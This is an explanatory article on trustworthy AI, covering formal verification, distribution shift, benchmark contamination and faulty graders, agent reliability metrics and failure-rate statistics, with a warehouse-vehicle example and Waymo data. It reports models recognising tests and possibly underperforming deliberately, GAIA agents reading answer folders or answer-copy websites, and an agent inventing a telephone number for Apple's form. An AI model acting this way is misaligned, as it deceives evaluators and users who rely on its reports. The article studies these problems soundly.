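# Trustworthy AI through verification and formal guarantees

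## What a guarantee about an AI system says

Trustworthy AI is a field of research on when people can justifiably rely on an AI system. Part of it draws on formal methods, the branch of computer science in which engineers state precisely what a system must do and then prove mathematically that it does so. Chip makers and software companies already use these methods on processors, operating systems and cloud services. AI systems are harder to verify. A machine-learned program gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and its owners often want to use it on streets, in hospitals or in warehouses, where nobody can list every situation beforehand (open-world deployment).

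Anyone who approves an AI system has to distinguish "it passed our tests" from "it will not fail in use". The second statement is a prediction, because tests cover a finite number of runs and the system may later run in circumstances the testers never thought of. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, have the same limitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world.

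Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's robotaxis handled a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. At some of them, however, the cars requested confirmation before proceeding. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the jams. The same procedure had worked in smaller outages, which gave good evidence about how the cars handled dark traffic lights but poor evidence about how they would handle thousands at once.

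### A vehicle that must stop for people

An invented example helps show what different kinds of evidence are worth. A driverless vehicle carries pallets around a warehouse where people also walk. Its camera sends images to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, which training adjusts using example pictures. When the network detects a person ahead, ordinary software applies the brakes.

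The vehicle drives at 2 m/s. After a person comes into view, 0.3 s pass before the brakes act, and the brakes then slow the vehicle at 2 m/s². With v for speed, t for the delay and a for the braking, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 2 × 0.3 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 m.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose the manufacturer runs 1,000 trials with people in the vehicle's path, and the vehicle stops every time. The statement "No failure was observed" is then true, but it covers only those 1,000 runs. Inferring from them that the vehicle will stop on the next run raises the philosophical problem of induction. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025) recalls Bertrand Russell's chicken, whose owner feeds it every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. Paulson adds a reason to worry more about software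 than about most machines. An experienced motorist can judge fairly well from a short drive how a car would manage a steep hill, but software can be like a car that drives beautifully yet might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

A statistical guarantee goes further by stating, with a given confidence, that failures are rarer than a given rate. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites the usual rule of thumb that if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, which still allows three failures every two days if the vehicle meets people 500 times a day. The bound holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as the vehicle's working day, and if the manufacturer does not change the software afterwards.

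The stopping-distance calculation supports a different kind of claim, that failure is impossible if a stated model holds. If the speed never exceeds 2 m/s, the delay never exceeds 0.3 s, the brakes always decelerate the vehicle by at least 2 m/s², and the person is standing still more than 1.6 m ahead when the delay begins, the vehicle cannot touch that person. This conditional guarantee covers every combination of speed, delay and braking within these limits, including those that did not occur in any trial. The research programme called guaranteed safe AI aims to make claims of this form about AI systems in general.

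Everything now hangs on the "if". Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, wrote the dependence as a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, m is the mathematical model, x is the material the designers used, such as training data, and Ĝ is the property they proved. On the right, w is the real system, e is its environment, and G is the property people want the system to have there. A is the assumption that links the two sides, and u stands for m, x, w and e together. If A fails, Ĝ is still a correct theorem about the model, but it no longer implies anything about the real system.

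The same three researchers collected 423 such assumptions from 104 papers on systems in which software controls something physical. Of the labels they attached to those assumptions, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. The low share for perception is worrying for the warehouse, where the brakes are easy to measure but the camera and the network may not detect every person in time. Li and colleagues found that authors often leave this sort of condition unstated.

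Without the "if", the claim would be "this vehicle cannot hit anyone", which cannot be guaranteed for any physical system. The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, is among the most thoroughly verified software in existence. Its developers have proved that its C code, and on some processors its binary code, matches its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions, including that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as advertised. If a cosmic ray alters the memory, the proof no longer applies. The developers conclude that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". They still consider the list an advantage, because a sceptic can examine a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code.

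In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification is impossible in principle, because a program runs on a physical computer and a proof about the program as a mathematical object cannot guarantee what the computer will do. Paulson replies that this argument works only against someone who thinks proof makes testing unnecessary. Physicists also prove theorems about models of planets and black holes, and the predictions are useful. Fetzer's argument rules out unconditional guarantees but still allows conditional ones, provided that somebody checks the conditions by other means.

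Tan argues that logical and statistical guarantees differ in kind and share no common scale, so these claims cannot be ranked from weak to strong. The vehicle example supports this. A trial uses the real brakes on the real floor, so it can expose a fault that nobody imagined. A proof applies only to what its writers described, but it covers even the one-in-a-million combination that 1,000 trials would almost certainly miss. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting that Rajeev Alur organised for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes a similar trade-off. Worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for large systems and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible, but they can miss rare events and need assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice.

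### Formal verification in three lines

Formal verification means showing by mathematical proof that a described system meets its specification in every case the description allows. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A program of three lines is enough to show the idea:

```
if x < 0:
    x = -x
return x
```

The program removes the minus sign from a whole number. The specification is that the result is never negative, for every whole number x. A tester would try some values, perhaps 5, −3 and 0. A verifier is a program or procedure that establishes whether the specification holds. Here it treats x as a symbol and follows both paths through the code. If x is below zero, the program returns −x, which is above zero. Otherwise it returns x, which is zero or more. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so checking both proves the specification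 for infinitely many inputs.

On a real computer the result can be different. Java's standard integers have 32 bits and run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest has no positive counterpart in that range, so negating it in Java returns the same negative number. One input in about 4.3 billion therefore breaks the specification, and a tester who tries a million random values has roughly one chance in 4,300 of finding it. A verifier that models 32-bit arithmetic produces that input as a counterexample, a specific case in which the program fails. A verifier that models unlimited whole numbers accepts the program. Its reasoning is valid, but its model describes the machine poorly.

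A specification can also fail to capture what its author wanted. For example, a program that returns 7 for every input satisfies the specification that the result is never negative. The seL4 developers warn that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Tan distinguishes soundness from fidelity. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim about the formal statement. Fidelity is whether the formal statement captures what people wanted, which soundness cannot ensure.

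### What changes when the program is learned

Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2021) starts from the traditional question in formal methods of whether a program M satisfies a property P, written M ⊨ P. When the program's environment matters, researchers add a description of it, E, and ask whether E, M ⊨ P. For the three-line program, M is the code, P is "never negative" and E describes the computer's arithmetic.

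Now let M be the network that detects people, whose rules nobody wrote down. A reader can find the purpose of each line in the three-line program, but Wing roughly describes a deep neural network as a vast tangle of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write. The network also works with probabilities and continuous quantities, while traditional tools were developed around discrete logic. The property "detect every person in the picture" is clear in English, but nobody has a formula that separates pictures with a person in them from all others. In practice, the developers use labelled examples instead, so the network is only as good a detector as the examples allow.

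There is a further difficulty in the words "for every". The three-line program should work for every whole number. No one expects the network to work for every possible picture, since most arrangements of pixels are meaningless speckle. Wing therefore brings the data into the question and asks whether

D, M ⊨ P,

that is, whether the learned model M satisfies P for data described by D. The description D might be a probability distribution or a random process that generates inputs. It has to cover the available data, which the developers used for training and testing, and also the unseen data, on which the system must work without having met them before.

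Wing sees a circularity here. Describing unseen data requires assumptions about them, and these may well be the same assumptions that went into building M. Suppose the vehicle's developers believe that warehouse staff walk upright in reflective vests. They train the network on pictures of such people and then write D as "upright people in reflective vests". A proof of D, M ⊨ P might succeed, but it would not cover a worker in a dark jacket who kneels to pick up a dropped box, because the developers' assumption left such workers out of both the training pictures and D.

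Traditional verification has a milder version of this problem, because engineers must also assume E and P at the start and often revise them during the proof. Wing suggests two ways to break the circle. One is to check D by an independent method, using the tools statisticians use to criticise their own models. The other is to start with a description small enough to inspect by hand and refine it in rounds, correcting D, M or P whenever an attempted proof exposes a fault. Either would probably catch the kneeling worker if somebody collected new pictures from the warehouse floor. Neither provides assurance about situations that appear in no data so far. Notes on Wing's (2025) lecture *Trustworthy AI* still list the specification of unseen data among the open questions.

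### When the data change

The standard theory of machine learning avoids the problem by assuming that training examples, test examples and the cases a system meets in use all come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of situation occurs with the same frequency in all three. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system met in training or testing and those it meets in use, which violates this assumption.

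Researchers commonly distinguish three forms of shift, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sets out, and all three could occur in the warehouse. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime pictures and then works at night. The same could happen in the warehouse if it starts working late under dim lamps, or if a degraded camera blurs its pictures. In label shift, how often each answer is correct changes. For example, the owner doubles the staff before Christmas, and people appear in far more of the pictures. In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. If the managers decide that the vehicle must now also stop for people behind a rope barrier, a picture that used to mean "drive on" now means "brake". Good results on the old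 data don't show that the system will work after any of these shifts, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that even perfect behaviour across the training data need not constrain what a model does elsewhere.

Engineers state a system's operating conditions, which are the circumstances in which people may use it and in which claims about it hold. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the limits of this with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. The manufacturer promised nothing about Chinese signs, because they lie outside the operating conditions. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the detector may still fail to recognise it if it appears in only a few training pictures. The rare sign is the more troublesome case because the manufacturer said the car could be used where that sign appears.

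Such cases arise on ordinary roads, even for an experienced operator. Waymo had completed more than 100 million driverless miles before the San Francisco power cut. In November 2026 it recalled all its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, situations familiar to every human driver. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number recalled at 4,488. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier.

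A shift can also undo a guarantee that doesn't involve learning. If a film of water on the warehouse floor halves the braking deceleration to 1 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 m. The calculation that gave 1.6 m contains no error, but a vehicle that relies on it will hit a person standing 2 m away.

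## Judging what a benchmark score says about deployment

Suppose the manufacturer of the warehouse vehicle reports that its network was right on 97% of 10,000 test pictures. This figure estimates how often the network would be right on other pictures from the same source. It applies to a particular warehouse only on the assumption that conditions there resemble those in the test (the closed-world assumption).

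Accuracy is a weighted average. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of each kind of situation, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the network's accuracy in each, then

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Suppose a network detects 99% of people who are standing and 60% of people who are crouching. If 95% of the test pictures show people standing and 5% show people crouching, its average detection rate is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.97. During stocktaking, 30% of the people in view are crouching, and the rate falls to 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.87. The error rate rises from 3% to 13% only because more people are crouching. A larger test set with the original proportions would only measure the 97% more precisely.

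The buyer of a vehicle can photograph the warehouse and count how many people crouch. It is harder to find out how often each kind of situation occurs for an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, software or machinery. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) starts from the classical engineering definition of reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. That definition needs a clear notion of failure, bounded operating conditions and a known mix of demands. An agent that browses the web may meet any page and any instruction, so nobody knows the mix. It may also reach the right result by an unsafe route, and people can disagree about whether that counts as failure.

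### Inputs the test did not represent

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original, which the researchers attributed to slightly harder pictures. Accuracy can fall further when the setting changes. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. On one of them, a network that detects tumours in microscope images scored 93.2% on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% on images from another hospital.

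Rewording a task can lower the accuracy of an agent built on a language model. Rabanser and colleagues rephrased each task in five ways that kept its meaning, much as one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". One of their benchmarks was GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant answers by browsing the web and handling files. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on GAIA, one agent with 68.5% accuracy kept 77% of that accuracy after rephrasing, so its accuracy fell to about 53%.

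A high score can also come from a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in the test data for the wrong reason. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the network ranked the pair correctly 93.1% of the time on test images from those two systems, but only 81.5% of the time at a third. Ranking X-rays only by the hospital system they came from achieved 86.1% on the first two. The researchers also showed that a network could identify the hospital system from the image almost perfectly, so a network could get much of the 93.1% score without detecting pneumonia.

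Even without an obvious shortcut, a test may fail to separate good models from bad ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of a network on the same pictures, varying only the random numbers used in training. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test pictures but more than 2 points on pixelated ones. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would have had no reason to prefer any copy.

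Princeton's GAIA results include a similar pair of agents, with accuracies of 34.4% and 33.2%. When the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, the first agent kept all of its accuracy and the second kept 62% of its own. Practitioners report similar differences less formally. In *Lecture 12* of a course on training language models, Lambert recalls that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with almost equal scores, and that people discovered the differences that mattered by using them on long tasks.

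### Leaked answers and faulty graders

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, a model has to repair a reported fault, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. The projects are public, so a model may have seen the official repair in training, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI recommended in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that developers move to another benchmark. Its audit, summarised in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official repair or the exact wording of some tasks from memory. By September 2026 the top score was 97%.

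*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect of contamination by removing the suspect tasks and recalculating the scores. For the ten best entries, the success rate fell by up to 11.8% (relative) on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark covering several programming languages. Removing tasks also changes the mix of tasks, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. On SWE-bench Verified, the drop was over 20% for tasks that would take a person one to four hours and under 10% for shorter ones. Contamination therefore distorts the score most on hard tasks, the ones a buyer would most like to delegate.

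OpenAI reports that leading models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, the replacement benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an audit that found leaked solutions and hidden grading information there too, and models scored substantially lower once the auditors removed this material.

Answers can also leak during the test. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three loopholes in its own GAIA setup. Agents could read a folder that held the correct answers, file paths contained the benchmark's name, and some agents went directly to websites with copies of the answers. The Princeton team closed all three loopholes before publishing its final results.

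A benchmark's grader can pass wrong answers or fail correct ones. *UTBoost* (Yu et al., 2025) added tests to SWE-bench and found 345 faulty repairs that the original tests had passed. OpenAI found the opposite error when it examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed and blamed the tests for 59.4% of them, as *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports. In the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contain errors such as a wrong answer key. Some of GPT-5.2's apparent failures there were due to these errors, since the model scored 51.6% on all 50 tasks and 67.7% on the 26 sound ones, according to Princeton's pages *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

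### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and conversation transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one item of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test item as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, versus 92% for the human comparison group. The experiment measured only recognition, and a model that recognises a test might not change its behaviour.

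Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that when a model recognises it is being tested, this threatens tests of conduct more than tests of ability. An agent can follow a rule only because it suspects it is being observed, but suspicion alone can't enable it to complete a difficult task. This argument applies only to successes, and a failure is weaker evidence about ability because a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform.

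### What repeated runs add

Most benchmarks for agents that operate a computer through its screen and mouse report a single run of each task, according to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). A user who gives an agent the same job every morning cares about more than one run. For repeated runs, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed.

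Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of one task. If its true success rate is 0.8 and the runs are independent, the probability that it succeeds ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, while the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten runs is almost 1. An advertisement could report the chance of at least one success, even though the product's owner will depend on it succeeding every time.

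Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. With p for the share of runs that succeed, the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that succeeds in 2 of 10 also scores 0.36, and one that always fails scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

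Accuracy and consistency are informative together. Imagine two agents with 60% accuracy on ten tasks. One always solves the same six and always fails the other four. Its consistency is 1, and its owner can assign it those six tasks and do the other four without it. The other agent has a 60% chance of solving each task. Its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04, and its owner can't make it more reliable by choosing which of the tasks to assign it.

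These estimates are rough when they come from few runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates pass^8 for an agent with 8 successes in 10 runs as the share of possible groups of eight runs that contain only successes. Only one of the 45 groups does, so the estimate is 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row are served well. But if the agent's true success rate were 0.8, that chance would be 17%. The method is correct on average over many batches of ten runs, but nine successes would give 20% and ten would give 100%, so a single batch gives little information about the chance of eight successes in a row. Rabanser's consistency score has a different problem with few runs. Over five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

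Running the same tasks more times does not make up for having few tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between repeated runs from variation between tasks. Running 26 tasks five times each yields 130 results, but they still cover only 26 tasks. The next section discusses how many trials are needed to support a claimed failure rate.

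Running an agent repeatedly on the same task can help an owner judge its results even without an answer key. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) covers six models, 19 tasks and 1,140 runs. Where an agent chose much the same tools in the same order each time, 90.2% of its results were correct, against 61.2% where the sequence varied. An owner could use an unstable sequence as a warning sign. A stable sequence is weaker evidence that the agent is reliable, since a model that has memorised an answer also repeats itself. *Cross-Context Verification* uses this kind of repetition to detect contamination.

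### Fifteen models and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues have made the broadest attempt so far to measure how agents fail as well as how often. They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and divided them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | How the team measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Five runs of each task under the same conditions |
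| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats and interfaces, rephrased instructions | Accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's confidence in its own answer, compared with the result |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | Another language model's review of each run |

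An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. It has good discrimination if it gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% for everything and succeeds 70% of the time has perfect calibration and no discrimination, so the owner can't use its confidence to decide which results to check. The Brier score combines both by averaging the squared gap between confidence and result.

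The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately, because an average could hide catastrophic behavior that occurs 1% of the time.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran them on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. They turned off the deliberate randomness in each model's output where the model allowed it, but the results still varied from run to run.

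Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. On the team's tracker, which combines both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. One agent with 27.6% accuracy has a reliability of 0.76, while another that is right almost twice as often has a reliability of 0.73. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

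The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which were all clearly more accurate than the earlier models. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The team also corrected the consistency formula, which had given zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed at all. The preprint's consistency figures are therefore too low, but the trend remained after the correction.

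How far reliability appears to lag behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and 0.81 reliability for that model, and Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.89 for its successor. The 19-point gain in accuracy looks much larger than the 0.08 gain in reliability, but the shortfalls from a perfect score shrank by nearly the same proportion, 48% for accuracy and 42% for reliability. The lack of progress on GAIA, whose open-ended web tasks are closer to open-world deployment, is harder to attribute to the choice of scale.

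In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that enough accuracy might make the other metrics redundant, since a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they say, that would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They also concede that agents would reach full reliability in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. The study's results from two benchmarks, each with a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), can't settle whether this forecast is right.

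The problem persists in newer models. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, three attempts at each analytical task. In one category, 11 of the agents never got every decision right on all three attempts at any task, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. The failures recurred across attempts, so retrying would not have fixed them. In another category, whenever GPT-6 Astra solved a task once, it solved it on all three attempts.

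### When a score is too low

The faults described so far mostly make systems look better than they are, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks also understate ability. An agent may fail because a website requires proof that it is human, because a service limits its requests, or because the testers gave it too small a budget. Testers running hundreds of tasks can't step in to clear such obstacles. A regulator may also want to know what agents can do at their best, since they may soon do it routinely, and an average score doesn't show this.

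The scaffold alone can nearly double a score. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page records 42.2% on the hard version with the Princeton team's own scaffold and 77.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code, which cost about half as much. The team also corrected some grading errors by hand, then declared the benchmark solved on the front page of *HAL*, its leaderboard for agents.

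Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose adding a few long tasks in real settings, where people can clear incidental obstacles and then read the full record of the agent's actions. In their first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They chose an easy app to test whether the agent could deal with certificates, forms, a privacy policy and Apple's review. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for help.

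In about 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to intervene five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, the agent found a way to cut the cost of checking from $35 to $3 an hour.

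A pass-or-fail benchmark would have recorded a success and missed several problems. The agent invented a telephone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The researchers suspect that counting requests for help may have encouraged this. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store page has a badly formatted screenshot. Apple's reviewers approved the app anyway, so acceptance by a real institution is also an imperfect test.

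One success shows that the task is possible but gives little evidence of how often the agent would manage it, since an agent that succeeds only once in twenty attempts could have happened to succeed on this one. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and add that such experiments can't be used to rank agents, because the difference between two runs of the same agent may exceed the difference between two agents. Apple's reviewers also raised no substantive objection, so the experiment didn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

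### Questions to put to a score

The person who has to approve a system can put these questions to whoever supplies the figure.

- Which complete system earned it? A different scaffold, budget or software version can change the result as much as a different model.
- How accurate is the system in each kind of situation? With separate figures, a warehouse owner can recalculate the average for a floor where 30% of people crouch. A kind of situation with no figure needs new tests.
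- Could the model have seen the answers, in training or during the test? Results on tasks written after its training are the best reply.
- Who checked the grader? Someone should read a sample of the passes as well as the failures.
- How many times did each task run, and on how many tasks did every run succeed?
- What happens to the score when users reword their instructions or a tool stops responding?
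- Did anything in the test tell the model that it was a test? If so, rule-following in ordinary use needs separate evidence.
- What did the worst failure do, and did the system give any warning before it?
- If the score is low, what stopped the system? A blocked website says little about its ability, and the obstacle may be gone next month.

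## Estimating failure rates from trials and operating records

Suppose the warehouse owner will accept the vehicle only if it misses at most one person in 10,000 encounters, where a miss means failing to detect somebody in time to stop. No trial can measure this rate exactly, but a long run without a miss would be very unlikely if the rate were above one in 10,000. A short calculation gives the number of encounters needed.

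### How many trials a failure rate needs

Let p be the probability of a miss in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the vehicle gets through n of them without a miss with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

Let α be the risk the owner will take of passing a vehicle whose miss rate is p. Setting e^(−pn) equal to α gives

n ≈ ln(1/α)/p.

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln 20 is about 3, which gives the 3/n rule. For p = 1/10,000, the owner needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss, or 60 days at 500 encounters a day. At 99% confidence, the number rises to about 46,000.

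The 95% means that a vehicle that misses one or more people in every 10,000 has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. A vehicle that passes isn't necessarily 95% likely to be good enough, because that also depends on what share of the vehicles manufacturers submit are bad.

If one miss occurs, the owner has to count the chance of one miss as well as the chance of none:

e^(−pn)(1 + pn) = 0.05.

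The solution is pn ≈ 4.74, so the trial needs about 47,400 encounters. The owner must choose between the two rules before the trial starts. If the owner plans 30,000 encounters and extends the trial to 47,400 only after seeing a miss, a vehicle with a miss rate of exactly one in 10,000 has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the manufacturer may restart the count after every miss, even a bad vehicle will eventually pass.

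A vehicle that meets the requirement can still fail the test. One that misses a person once in every 20,000 encounters on average has half the miss rate the owner allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. A manufacturer who wants to pass on the first attempt needs a vehicle much better than the requirement.

All these figures assume that the encounters are independent and drawn from the owner's mix of situations. If the vehicle misses a worker because of a dark coat, it will probably keep missing that worker all afternoon. Thirty thousand encounters with the same twenty people therefore provide much less information than thirty thousand independent ones.

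The same arithmetic applies to a product announcement. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The upper limit on the true failure rate depends on the number of attempts. At 95% confidence, it is 17.6% for 1 failure in 25 attempts, 8.9% for 4 in 100, and 5.2% for 40 in 1,000. Even the observed 4% is 400 times the rate the warehouse owner wants. A factory may still find it acceptable, since a person can pick up a dropped part.

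### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems must fail so rarely that no practical trial could be long enough to confirm it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose probability of failure must lie between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours. To support a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over one hour, the formula requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

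The two NASA researchers also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. These models still required excessive testing. Backup versions of the software help only to the extent that they fail independently, which is hard to establish.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure the probability of surviving x more hours is

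t/(t + x).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Someone with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can predict a longer failure-free run, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the trial. The software may be reliable enough to run for a million hours without failing, but a 1,000-hour trial cannot demonstrate it.

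*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of arithmetic to self-driving cars. According to official figures reported by Fortune (2016), 32,028 people died on US roads in 2013, when Americans drove about 3 trillion miles. That is 1.07 deaths per 100 million miles, so a car would have to drive about 280 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is no deadlier than the average. A count of k deaths has a relative error of about 1.96/√k at 95% confidence, so measuring the car's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 9 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 13 years to cover the 280 million miles and 410 years to cover the 9 billion.

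Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate that autonomous cars are safe before companies offer them to the public. At the time, Paddock said, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Evidence that nobody could collect before deployment has therefore accumulated while the cars shared the road with the public.

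### What the robotaxi records show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company's safety data hub compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
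| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

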